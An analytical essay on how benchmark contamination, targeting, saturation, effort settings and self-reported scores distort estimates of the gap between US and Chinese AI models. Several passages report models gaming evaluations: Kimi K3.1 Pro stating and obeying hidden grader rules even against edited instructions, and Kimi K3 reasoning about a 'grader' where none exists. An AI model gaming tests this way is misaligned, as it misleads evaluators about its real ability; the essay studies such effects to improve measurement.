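Some of the money spent on running a model at its highest effort setting is wasted. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and three versions of GPT-5.6, at different effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on a set of software problems rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the model made nearly twice as many calls.

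Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, made about 22 calls per task, compared with five at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that leaving the setting blank can also affect a comparison, because the default differs between models, sometimes between models from the same provider.

Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort setting and raising it only after a failed check matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting, at a lower cost for most of the closed models. CAISI ran both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini at their highest settings, so its ratio might differ for customers who work this way.

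The same approach can combine models from both countries. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that sells AI measurement tools, told Fortune that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. If that claim is accurate, a company could try the Chinese model first and send the failures to an American one. Its average cost would be 0.2 + 0.25 × 1, or 45% of the cost of using the American model for everything. The saving depends on spotting the failures, and the company would still need the American model for a quarter of its work.

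### Price and computing work

Providers set prices to make a profit, or at a loss to win customers, and can change them while the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 21 cents per index task in mid-July. After OpenAI cut its prices, Luna cost 5 cents, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. An updated DeepSeek V4 Flash with a similar score cost 3 cents. OpenAI's price cut changed the cost gap between the two countries' models without making Luna more capable.

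The amount of computation is closer to what limits a country short of chips. For each token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, and in many large models they are a small share of the total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but only 104 billion active ones, so it needs about 208 billion operations per token. It uses 48,000 output tokens per index task, which take about 10 quadrillion operations.

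The same calculation is impossible for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI hasn't published its size. When both models scored 44, Kimi K3 wrote 2.4 times as many tokens, so it did more computing on output unless GPT-5.6 Sol has more than about 250 billion active parameters. scaling01 cites estimates that GPT-5.6 has close to 3 trillion parameters in total. If it used the same share of them for each token as Kimi K3 does, Kimi K3 would have done about 2.2 times as much computing on output. But the total is a guess, and no public evidence supports the assumption about the active share.

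The rule also leaves out the computing needed to compare each token with the earlier text, a step called attention, which grows as the text gets longer. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Fortune that Chinese developers had found ways to cut those calculations by an order of magnitude. An estimate based on parameters would not include that saving, which matters most for agents with long histories. It would also leave out differences in chips and in how efficiently a provider uses them.

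Which of these measures to use depends on the question. The table shows each one for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3 of the index.

| Measure | Question it answers | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable result | What can the model do if cost doesn't matter? | 44 points | 47 points |
| Result per token | How much must it write to reach 44 points? | 48,000 tokens per task | 20,000 tokens per task |
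| Result per dollar | What does a customer pay for 44 points? | $2.00 per task | $1.18 per task |
| Result per unit of computing | How much work can a limited supply of chips do? | about 10 quadrillion operations per task, output only | unknown |

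## How tests go stale and when that distorts a gap

Tests become less reliable with age, and adjusting for tokens or cost does not correct a misleading score. Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have entered a model's training data. Benchmark targeting means that a developer has trained the model on tasks that imitate the test without copying its questions. Both raise a score above what the model would earn on new tasks. Saturation means that the best models all score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them, so it mostly hides real differences.

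### Contamination

If a model has seen some of a test's questions in training, its score is an average of two accuracies:

score = e × m + (1 − e) × a

Here e is the share of questions the model has seen, m is its accuracy on those, and a is its accuracy on new questions. Suppose model A would get 60% of new questions right, but it has seen a fifth of the test and gets 95% of those questions right. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60, or 67%. Model B, which has seen none of the questions, scores 70%. A appears to be 3 points behind B, when the true gap is 10. If the leader's score on this test had been rising by 2 points a month, A would look six weeks behind instead of five months.

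| Share seen by A | Share seen by B | Score of A | Score of B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 20% | none | 67 | 70 | 3 |
| 20% | 20% | 67 | 75 | 8 |
| 20% | 28% | 67 | 77 | 10 |
| none | 20% | 60 | 75 | 15 |

When both models have seen the same fifth of the questions, both scores are too high, but the gap is still 8 of the full 10 points. Most of the distortion comes from differences in exposure. B, the better model, would have solved more of the leaked questions anyway, so it needs slightly more exposure than A to restore the full gap.

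The example assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, but Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data. If A could have solved 85% of the leaked fifth without the leak, the leak would add only 2 points to its score instead of 7.

Researchers have traditionally looked for indirect signs of contamination, such as whether a model can complete a test question from its first half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by a team from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, uses a stricter check on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The team gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question from the same test as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options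 and correct answer, when none of that was in the input.

The table shows results for three of the 20 benchmarks: HumanEval (short programming problems), OpenBookQA (school science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The last two columns show the average score on all 20, before and after the team marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average before | Average after |
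|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash dropped from first place to last. It had memorized the HumanEval problems so exactly that it reproduced a typing error in one of them, which is very direct evidence of contamination.

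The adjusted scores do not estimate true ability, because they give no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2 to 17.2 under this rule. The same figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others. If ERNIE had not trained on the others, the leak added about 5 points to its score, not the 74 that the adjustment removes. But the check finds only the questions that a model writes out, so ERNIE may have trained on the others too.

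All four models are Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't run the same check on them, and the results can't show whether contamination narrows the gap between the countries. The results do show that the effect of contamination differs greatly among Chinese models. It added little to the score of DeepSeek, which appears in far more gap estimates than Baidu does.

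The same paper looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents graded by hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the team asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the instructions never mention. During normal work, its output stated a hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, according to an automatic judge, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

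Vocal ranges are in music textbooks, so a single match could be a good guess. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an earlier result that is harder to explain as guessing. Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule. If the model solved all nine tasks only because it had learned the hidden rules, its score would be 14 points too high. The inflation is probably smaller, since the model may have failed some of the nine and could have solved others without the rules.

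### Benchmark targeting

Targeting leaves no copied questions to find, so the sign to look for is a score that rises on one benchmark without a similar rise on other tests of the same skill.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) produced this effect experimentally with reworded test questions, which fall between copies and imitations. They began with Olmo 3, a small model whose training data are public. The data contained reworded versions of at least 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and all of those in another, MBPP. Developers' usual filters look mainly for matching strings of text. All the filters combined caught 11% of the reworded CodeForces problems and less than 1% of those from MBPP.

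The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had kept out of training. It did not rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored near chance there, so the comparison is weak. When reworded questions made up only four in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Two generations of Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed the same gain.

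This kind of gain is harder to correct for than a leak because it raises scores even on questions the model has never seen. Keeping half of a benchmark's questions secret and publishing the rest is therefore not enough to protect it. In the formula above, the gain raises a instead of e. Ten extra points for model A alone would erase the invented gap.

One way to detect targeting is to change the tasks slightly. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turns competition problems into templates and generates several versions of each. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a small Alibaba model, scored 38.5% lower on variants of problems from a 2023 competition. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because a model can solve one version of a problem and make a mistake on the next. Variants can also miss some targeting, because they require the same reasoning as the original.

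MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, applies the idea to agents. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of the 113 software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

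The modified tasks may be harder, so those falls don't prove targeting on their own. They affect a gap estimate only if one model falls further than another. These two fell by 13.3 and 15.8 points, and with 89 tasks that difference could be due to chance. The rerun included no American model, so it can't show whether the modified tasks would widen the gap between the countries.

A model's reasoning can also contain signs of targeting. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a blog post from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader" in its reasoning, even on tasks that had none. The company had not noticed this habit in any other model. The habit suggests heavy training on graded tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks were used or how much they raised the model's scores. Kimi K3 also ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private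 set of office tasks, so the habit doesn't mean that the model's ability is fake.

Ho and colleagues looked for benchmark targeting across the whole industry by estimating models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that developers are known to optimize for and once from other benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. Since they averaged over all models, a few developers could still have targeted benchmarks heavily without affecting the result much.

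### Saturation

Esposito and Zhang's formula describes how a question loses its power to separate models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The question's difficulty is θ, the frontier's ability is c, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or become predictable. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, so a question is most informative when the best models have roughly an even chance of solving it. It becomes less informative as they improve further, even if it has not leaked.

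As the earlier Elo example showed, the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in scores on an easier test, and very little difference when both models score near 100%. For example, if two models are one unit of log-odds apart and the weaker one scores 95%, the stronger one scores 98%, a gap of six questions on a 200-question test.

This compression doesn't by itself change a lag measured in months. It distorts the estimate when the remaining differences between models' scores are smaller than the errors in the test. A trailing model then appears level with the leader's newest model as well as its older ones, and the lag can look close to zero. Saturation makes gaps look smaller in this way whichever country leads.

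Agent tests have stopped separating the top agents sooner than their scores suggest. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the public tests CAISI uses, neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's own checks. A small lead on that test is therefore little evidence of which country's model is better.

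The usual fix for a saturated test is a harder one, but Dong and colleagues found that much of the saturation came from pass/fail scoring. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the ten best agents have different contest scores, but they all tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Partial credit would separate them again without new tasks.

### Comparing a test with its next edition

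Testing models on a new edition of an old test gives a rough measure of how much their old scores were inflated. In an early example from 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K. Yi, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scored 8 points lower on the new questions than on GSM8K. It lost a quarter of its score, the largest drop of any model they tested. Yi is long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

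The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, publishes 30 new questions every February. A model that finished training before February 2025 can't have seen the 2025 questions. Artificial Analysis tested many mid-2025 models on both the 2024 and 2025 editions. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Country | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | China | 89.3 | 76.0 | −13.3 |
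| MiniMax-M1 80k | China | 84.7 | 61.0 | −23.7 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | China | 84.0 | 82.0 | −2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 69.3 | 57.0 | −12.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | China | 52.0 | 41.0 | −11.0 |
| Grok 4 | US | 94.3 | 92.7 | −1.6 |
| o4-mini (high) | US | 94.0 | 90.7 | −3.3 |
| o3 | US | 90.3 | 88.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 88.7 | 87.7 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | US | 82.3 | 73.3 | −9.0 |
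| GPT-4.1 | US | 43.7 | 34.7 | −9.0 |

In the full set, scores fell by an average of 13.7 points for the seven Chinese entries and 4.1 points for the eleven American ones. The gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly doubled, from 5.0 points on the 2024 questions to 10.7 on the 2025 ones. If the newer edition is the fairer test, the older one understated the American lead by about half.

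The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. With 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so DeepSeek R1's fall amounts to four questions. Kimi K2 appears twice in the data under slightly different names, with 2025 scores of 57.0 and 49.5. The Chinese models lost 21% of their original scores, and the Western ones (the American models plus one from France) lost 10%. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the Western figure depends heavily on GPT-4o, which dropped from 15 to 6.

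Results from two other testers show a smaller difference in the same direction. GAIR's scores fell by 19.4% for Chinese models and 15.6% for Western ones. Scores from Vals AI, a testing company, fell by 11.2% and 10.8%, respectively. Both sets of results include more weak models, which adds noise.

The two editions may also differ in difficulty. Human contestants did about 4% better in 2025, so the exam wasn't harder for people, but it may have been harder for models. One model in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) scored 57.3% on the 2023 AIME, 67.9% on the 2024 AIME and 52.5% on the 2025 AIME. Memorization can't easily explain why it scored 10 points higher on the 2024 exam than on the older 2023 one, so differences between the exams can cause swings of that size.

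*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for differences in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 tests by comparing models with human contestants. It predicted each model's 2024 score from its 2025 score, assuming the model kept the same rank among humans. Many models beat that prediction by 10% to 20%, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition, probably because fewer developers had its questions in their training data.

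Balunovic and colleagues conclude that most leading models, including American ones, had been contaminated with AIME 2024. They also found that eight of the 2025 questions had already appeared online in similar form. Several models in the table came out months after February 2025 and could have trained on the 2025 questions. Both problems would make the measured falls too small.

A model can also do worse on a new edition because it runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model that scored 58.5% on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on those from 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62% of the old questions but only 36.7% of the new ones, and it was right on every new question it finished. The paper concludes that the new questions were harder or less familiar and that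 the model was not relying on memorized answers. But a partly memorized solution could also help a model finish, so the lower completion rate on new questions doesn't rule out contamination.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared grades on problems from before and after each model's training cut-off, and found the largest difference in an American model. All three models did better on the older problems, by 1.01 grade points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek R1 0528. The paper rates only Gemini's difference as significant. Gemini's figure is also the least certain, because Gemini had the latest cut-off and so only a fifth of the problems were new to it.

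New editions of a test sometimes include repairs as well as new questions. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives pass rates before and after repairs to faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On one programming task, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old checker had accepted wrong answers. A change in score between two editions can therefore result from the repairs rather than from a change in the models' abilities.

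These comparisons give some reason to think that several Chinese models of mid-2025 had gained more from old mathematics tests than the leading American models. They don't justify subtracting the same amount from every Chinese model's score, because Qwen3's score fell by only 2 points and every model in the table is more than a year old.

### Scores that developers report themselves

If Chinese developers exaggerated their results more than American ones did, comparing developers' published scores with independent ones might reveal it. *Close, But How Close?* (2026) makes that comparison. It is the work of one fellow, Sam Donahue, at SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. It combines data from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the website LLM Stats on 447 models, but it has only 194 matched pairs of scores, each consisting of a developer's own score and an independent score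 for the same model on the same benchmark.

Developers' own scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant. The p-value is 0.29 on the project's results page and 0.13 in Donahue's description.

The 5 points are more likely to come from how developers run and report the tests than from contamination. Developers may use better prompts or higher effort settings, or report the best of several runs. Both scores in a pair come from the same questions, so a model that had memorized them would do well on both, and subtracting one score from the other would remove most of the effect. A country's models could therefore be heavily contaminated and still show no excess in this comparison.

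The sample is also too small to show that the two countries are equal. If the 194 pairs were split evenly between them, a true difference of about 3 points could easily go undetected. That is as large as some published estimates of the whole gap.

Donahue also calculates the gap and gets between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the index. The smallest figure comes from using only independent scores, which Donahue attributes to removing the inflation in self-reported scores. That is hard to reconcile with the main finding, because if both countries inflate their scores equally, removing the inflation should leave the gap roughly unchanged. The different mix of tests and units is a more likely reason.

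The 5-point difference between developers' own scores and independent ones matters when a comparison mixes the two. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each score 75% in independent tests and 80% in their developers' own tests. A headline comparing the Chinese developer's 80% with the American model's independent 75% would show a Chinese lead of 5 points. Using the developers' figures for both models would show no gap.

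## What unpublished and newer tests show

DeepSeek's own results placed V4 Pro, its leading model of April 2026, about two months behind the American frontier and about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's May evaluation placed it about eight months behind, with performance more like that of GPT-5, from August 2025.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the whole set in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing where DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine were held-out tests, meaning their tasks are unpublished.

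One of these is PortBench, the program-rewriting test, which CAISI built. A model's score is the share of hidden checks that its rewritten program passes. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks a few outside companies may have seen. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around these puzzles, at least two people without special training solved each task. The organizers report top scores only on their unpublished sets, to limit contamination.

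| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, % | Claude Opus 4.6, % | GPT-5.5, % | DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5, Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | unpublished | 44 | 60 | 78 | 262 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 | 258 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 32 | 46 | 71 | 286 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | public | 74 | 79 | 81 | 70 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74 | 72 | 79 | 48 |
| GPQA-Diamond | public | 90 | 91 | 96 | 170 |
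| OTIS-AIME-2025 | public | 97 | 92 | 100 | undefined |
| PUMaC 2024 | public | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | public | 96 | 94 | 99 | 246 |

The last column, which is not from CAISI, converts each pair of scores to log-odds and then to Elo points, on the assumption that all the tasks on a benchmark are equally hard.

CAISI rates DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, using its own statistical model, the one-parameter form of IRT. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

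That overall gap is larger than any single-test gap in the table because the simple conversion understates the difference when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose two models are 347 points apart, and half the tasks on a test are easy and half are hard. The weaker model solves 88% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, and the stronger model solves 98% and 50%. Their total scores are 50% and 74%, which convert to a gap of only about 180 points. So the last column is better for comparing tests than for measuring the full gap, and even that comparison is rough.

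### How much of the contrast is saturation

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, which are both held-out tests, but by only 6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. GPT-5.5 scores so close to the maximum on GPQA-Diamond that there is little room for a gap in percentage points. In Elo points, the gap is 262 on PortBench and 170 on GPQA-Diamond, a ratio of about one and a half to one instead of almost six to one. The difference in percentage gaps is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had prepared for the public test.

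If DeepSeek V4 Pro had also been 262 Elo points behind on GPQA-Diamond, it would have scored 84%, 12 percentage points below GPT-5.5. Saturation therefore accounts for the drop from 34 percentage points to 12, leaving only the drop from 12 to 6 to be explained by freshness or other factors. Chance alone might explain that remaining drop, since the 92-point Elo difference between the two gaps has a standard error of nearly 90 points, based on the standard errors in a later CAISI report.

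Faulty questions also matter more when scores are this close to the maximum. If 3% of the official answers to GPQA-Diamond were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%, and the gap on that test would be about 350 Elo points, more than on PortBench. On SMT 2025, which has 58 mathematics problems, a difference of fewer than two problems produces the 246-point gap.

A better comparison uses the four tests on which GPT-5.5 scored between 78% and 81%, because saturation affects them about equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and 46% on ARC-AGI-2, which are unpublished, and 74% on both of the public tests, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. Saturation can't explain the lower scores on the unpublished tests, but the freshness of those tests could.

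Results on CTF-Archive-Diamond suggest that the freshness of tests doesn't explain the whole gap. Its 285 security puzzles are public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro is further behind on them than on either held-out test. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% score from a subset of the puzzles, but the gap would still be about 250 Elo points if the true score were 37%. UK AISI and CAISI also found a large gap for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The most serious result is running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 didn't achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

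The type of task could also explain these results. PortBench and the security tests require long sessions with software tools, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has a new rule. A model that was weaker at long or unfamiliar problems would do badly on all of them, even if its training data included no questions from the other tests. SWE-Bench Verified doesn't fit this explanation very well, though, because it also tests agents.

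DeepSeek's choice of tests may have contributed too. Its claim of near parity concerned Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, not GPT-5.5. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 to within a point or beat it on all five science and mathematics benchmarks. It trailed by 112 Elo points on PortBench, 120 on ARC-AGI-2 and 103 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and DeepSeek's technical report covered none of the three. If a developer publishes the tests on which its model does best, the model will look closer to the frontier even if it was never trained on their questions.

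CAISI's nine tests can't show which of these explanations is right, but they do show that DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks missed large weaknesses. The exact figure of eight months also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. Each field counts equally, so ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only tests in their fields, each have a fifth of the weight, and PortBench has a tenth. These three tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was furthest behind Opus 4.6, therefore have half the total weight.

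### GLM-5.2 and the choice of American model

In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this, citing PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The older Opus 4.6 also did significantly better.

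Z.ai's claim also fails on public tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The table below gives the results of both software tests in Elo points, converted as before.

| GLM-5.2 compared with | Gap on SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Gap on PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 138 | 134 |
| Mythos Preview | 180 | 300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 278 |

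These gaps have standard errors of about 30 to 45 points, and the conversion is less exact because PortBench gives partial credit. Still, the unpublished test barely changes the gap with Opus 4.8 but widens the gap with GPT-5.5 nearly fivefold.

Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern as the Chinese models. It beat GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Anthropic and Z.ai may both have gained from training on problems like those in SWE-Bench Verified, or OpenAI's models may simply be good at translating programs. In either case, an analyst who used only GPT-5.5 as the American model would overestimate the effect of using newer tests, because part of the apparent effect reflects differences between American companies.

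GLM-5.2's estimated lag is six months, compared with eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the difference may partly reflect the choice of tests. CAISI's July tests did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had one of its weakest results. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 43.8%. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so GLM-5.2 could be slightly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro but is unlikely to be much better.

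### Kimi K3 on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2

FrontierMath gives an even wider gap than PortBench. Its hardest tier has 43 problems, only two of them public, and some would take a specialist days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of this tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. That is a gap of about 460 Elo points. Kimi K3 was also behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, so its lag there was more than seven months, compared with the 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 calculated from a mix of tests.

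The gap on FrontierMath might have remained even if its problems had been public. The leading models from both countries score above 90% on the public mathematics tests in CAISI's set, so those tests can't show a gap of this size. FrontierMath separates the models mainly because it is much harder. Keeping its problems secret makes the scores more trustworthy, but comparing it with these easier tests doesn't show how much secrecy changes the gap.

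OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in the easier tiers of the version in use in March 2026, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the remaining problems and solutions, so it could check directly whether access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro.

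| GPT-5.4 Pro's success rate | Material OpenAI had | Material Epoch AI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others, but in Tier 4 it did much worse on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The sets of problems are small and may differ in difficulty, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage. But Anthropic had no such access, and its models were also far ahead of Kimi K3, so OpenAI's access is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the countries.

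ARC-AGI-2 has both a public set and an unpublished one, which allows a similar check on Kimi K3. ARC Prize's page on the model lists a score of 60.4% on the semi-private tasks at maximum effort. It also lists the model's result on each of the 120 public tasks, of which it passed 68, or 57%. If Moonshot had trained the model on the public puzzles, the public score should have been higher than the semi-private one. The standard error of the public score is about 4.5 points, and the two sets may differ slightly in difficulty or scoring, so the comparison rules out a large effect but not a small one. Training on puzzles of the same kind could also have raised both scores.

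Unpublished tests can become saturated too. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which amounts to one missed problem. A better American model could not score measurably higher, while Chinese models still have room to improve. The gap on this test will therefore tend to shrink even if the American lead stays the same.

### When the tests are new but public

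Using newer tests for each generation of models gives a different estimate of the gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. They argue against using a fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark can separate only the models of its own time. They divided recent history into three eras and chose about four benchmarks for each. Within an era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100, scaled the other results to match and took a simple average.

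For the "reasoning" era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, their tests included competition mathematics and very specialized exam questions. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. For the "agentic" era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, they used newer tests of coding, web research and customer service to limit memorization. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5.

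Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era. The latest drop is close to half only if the starting point is Opus 4.5. If the starting point is GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks later and scored higher on the same tests, the time fell by less than a third. The trend is weak evidence about the next era because it covers only three eras and analysts choose where each begins.

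Longer safety testing by American companies can't explain why the measured catch-up time fell, because the delay between the end of training and release got shorter. The delay was 218 days for GPT-4 and an estimated 114 days for the model behind Fable 5.

The catch-up times contradict the other evidence less than they seem to. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 took six months to reach the level of GPT-5.2, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had more capable models. The six-month figure is therefore a backward-looking lag, measured on a single day. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using a largely different set of tests, so the two analyses agree almost exactly about that model.

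The two sets of tests give different results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that is ahead in SemiAnalysis's tests but more than seven months behind on FrontierMath. The type of task explains part of the difference, since the SemiAnalysis tests cover agents and coding but not advanced mathematics. Training aimed at the benchmarks might explain another part. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can build training exercises that closely mimic public benchmarks, and they still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work, partly because its software is better.

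One of their four current tests is DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell on modified DeepSWE tasks, but this result is inconclusive because the researchers tested no American model alongside it. There is reason to doubt that Kimi K3 was ahead of Fable 5, but there is no good measurement of how much targeting contributed.

Other recent tests also give mixed results:

- On Arena's test of web-page design, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 by 1,679 points to 1,631. Nobody can memorize users' requests in advance, although a developer can still train for the style voters like.
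- On a test of tax work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max 16.7% each and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 16.1%. GPT-6 Astra ranks above all three. Kimi K3 scored 12.2%, the same as xAI's Grok 4.7.
- On CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks, every model scored zero at the end of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026 and that Kimi K3 had reached the same threshold by the summer, which suggests a lag of roughly half a year or less.

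ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, seems to show a wide gap between US and Chinese models. It puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment where it has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 78.1% for the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 98%.

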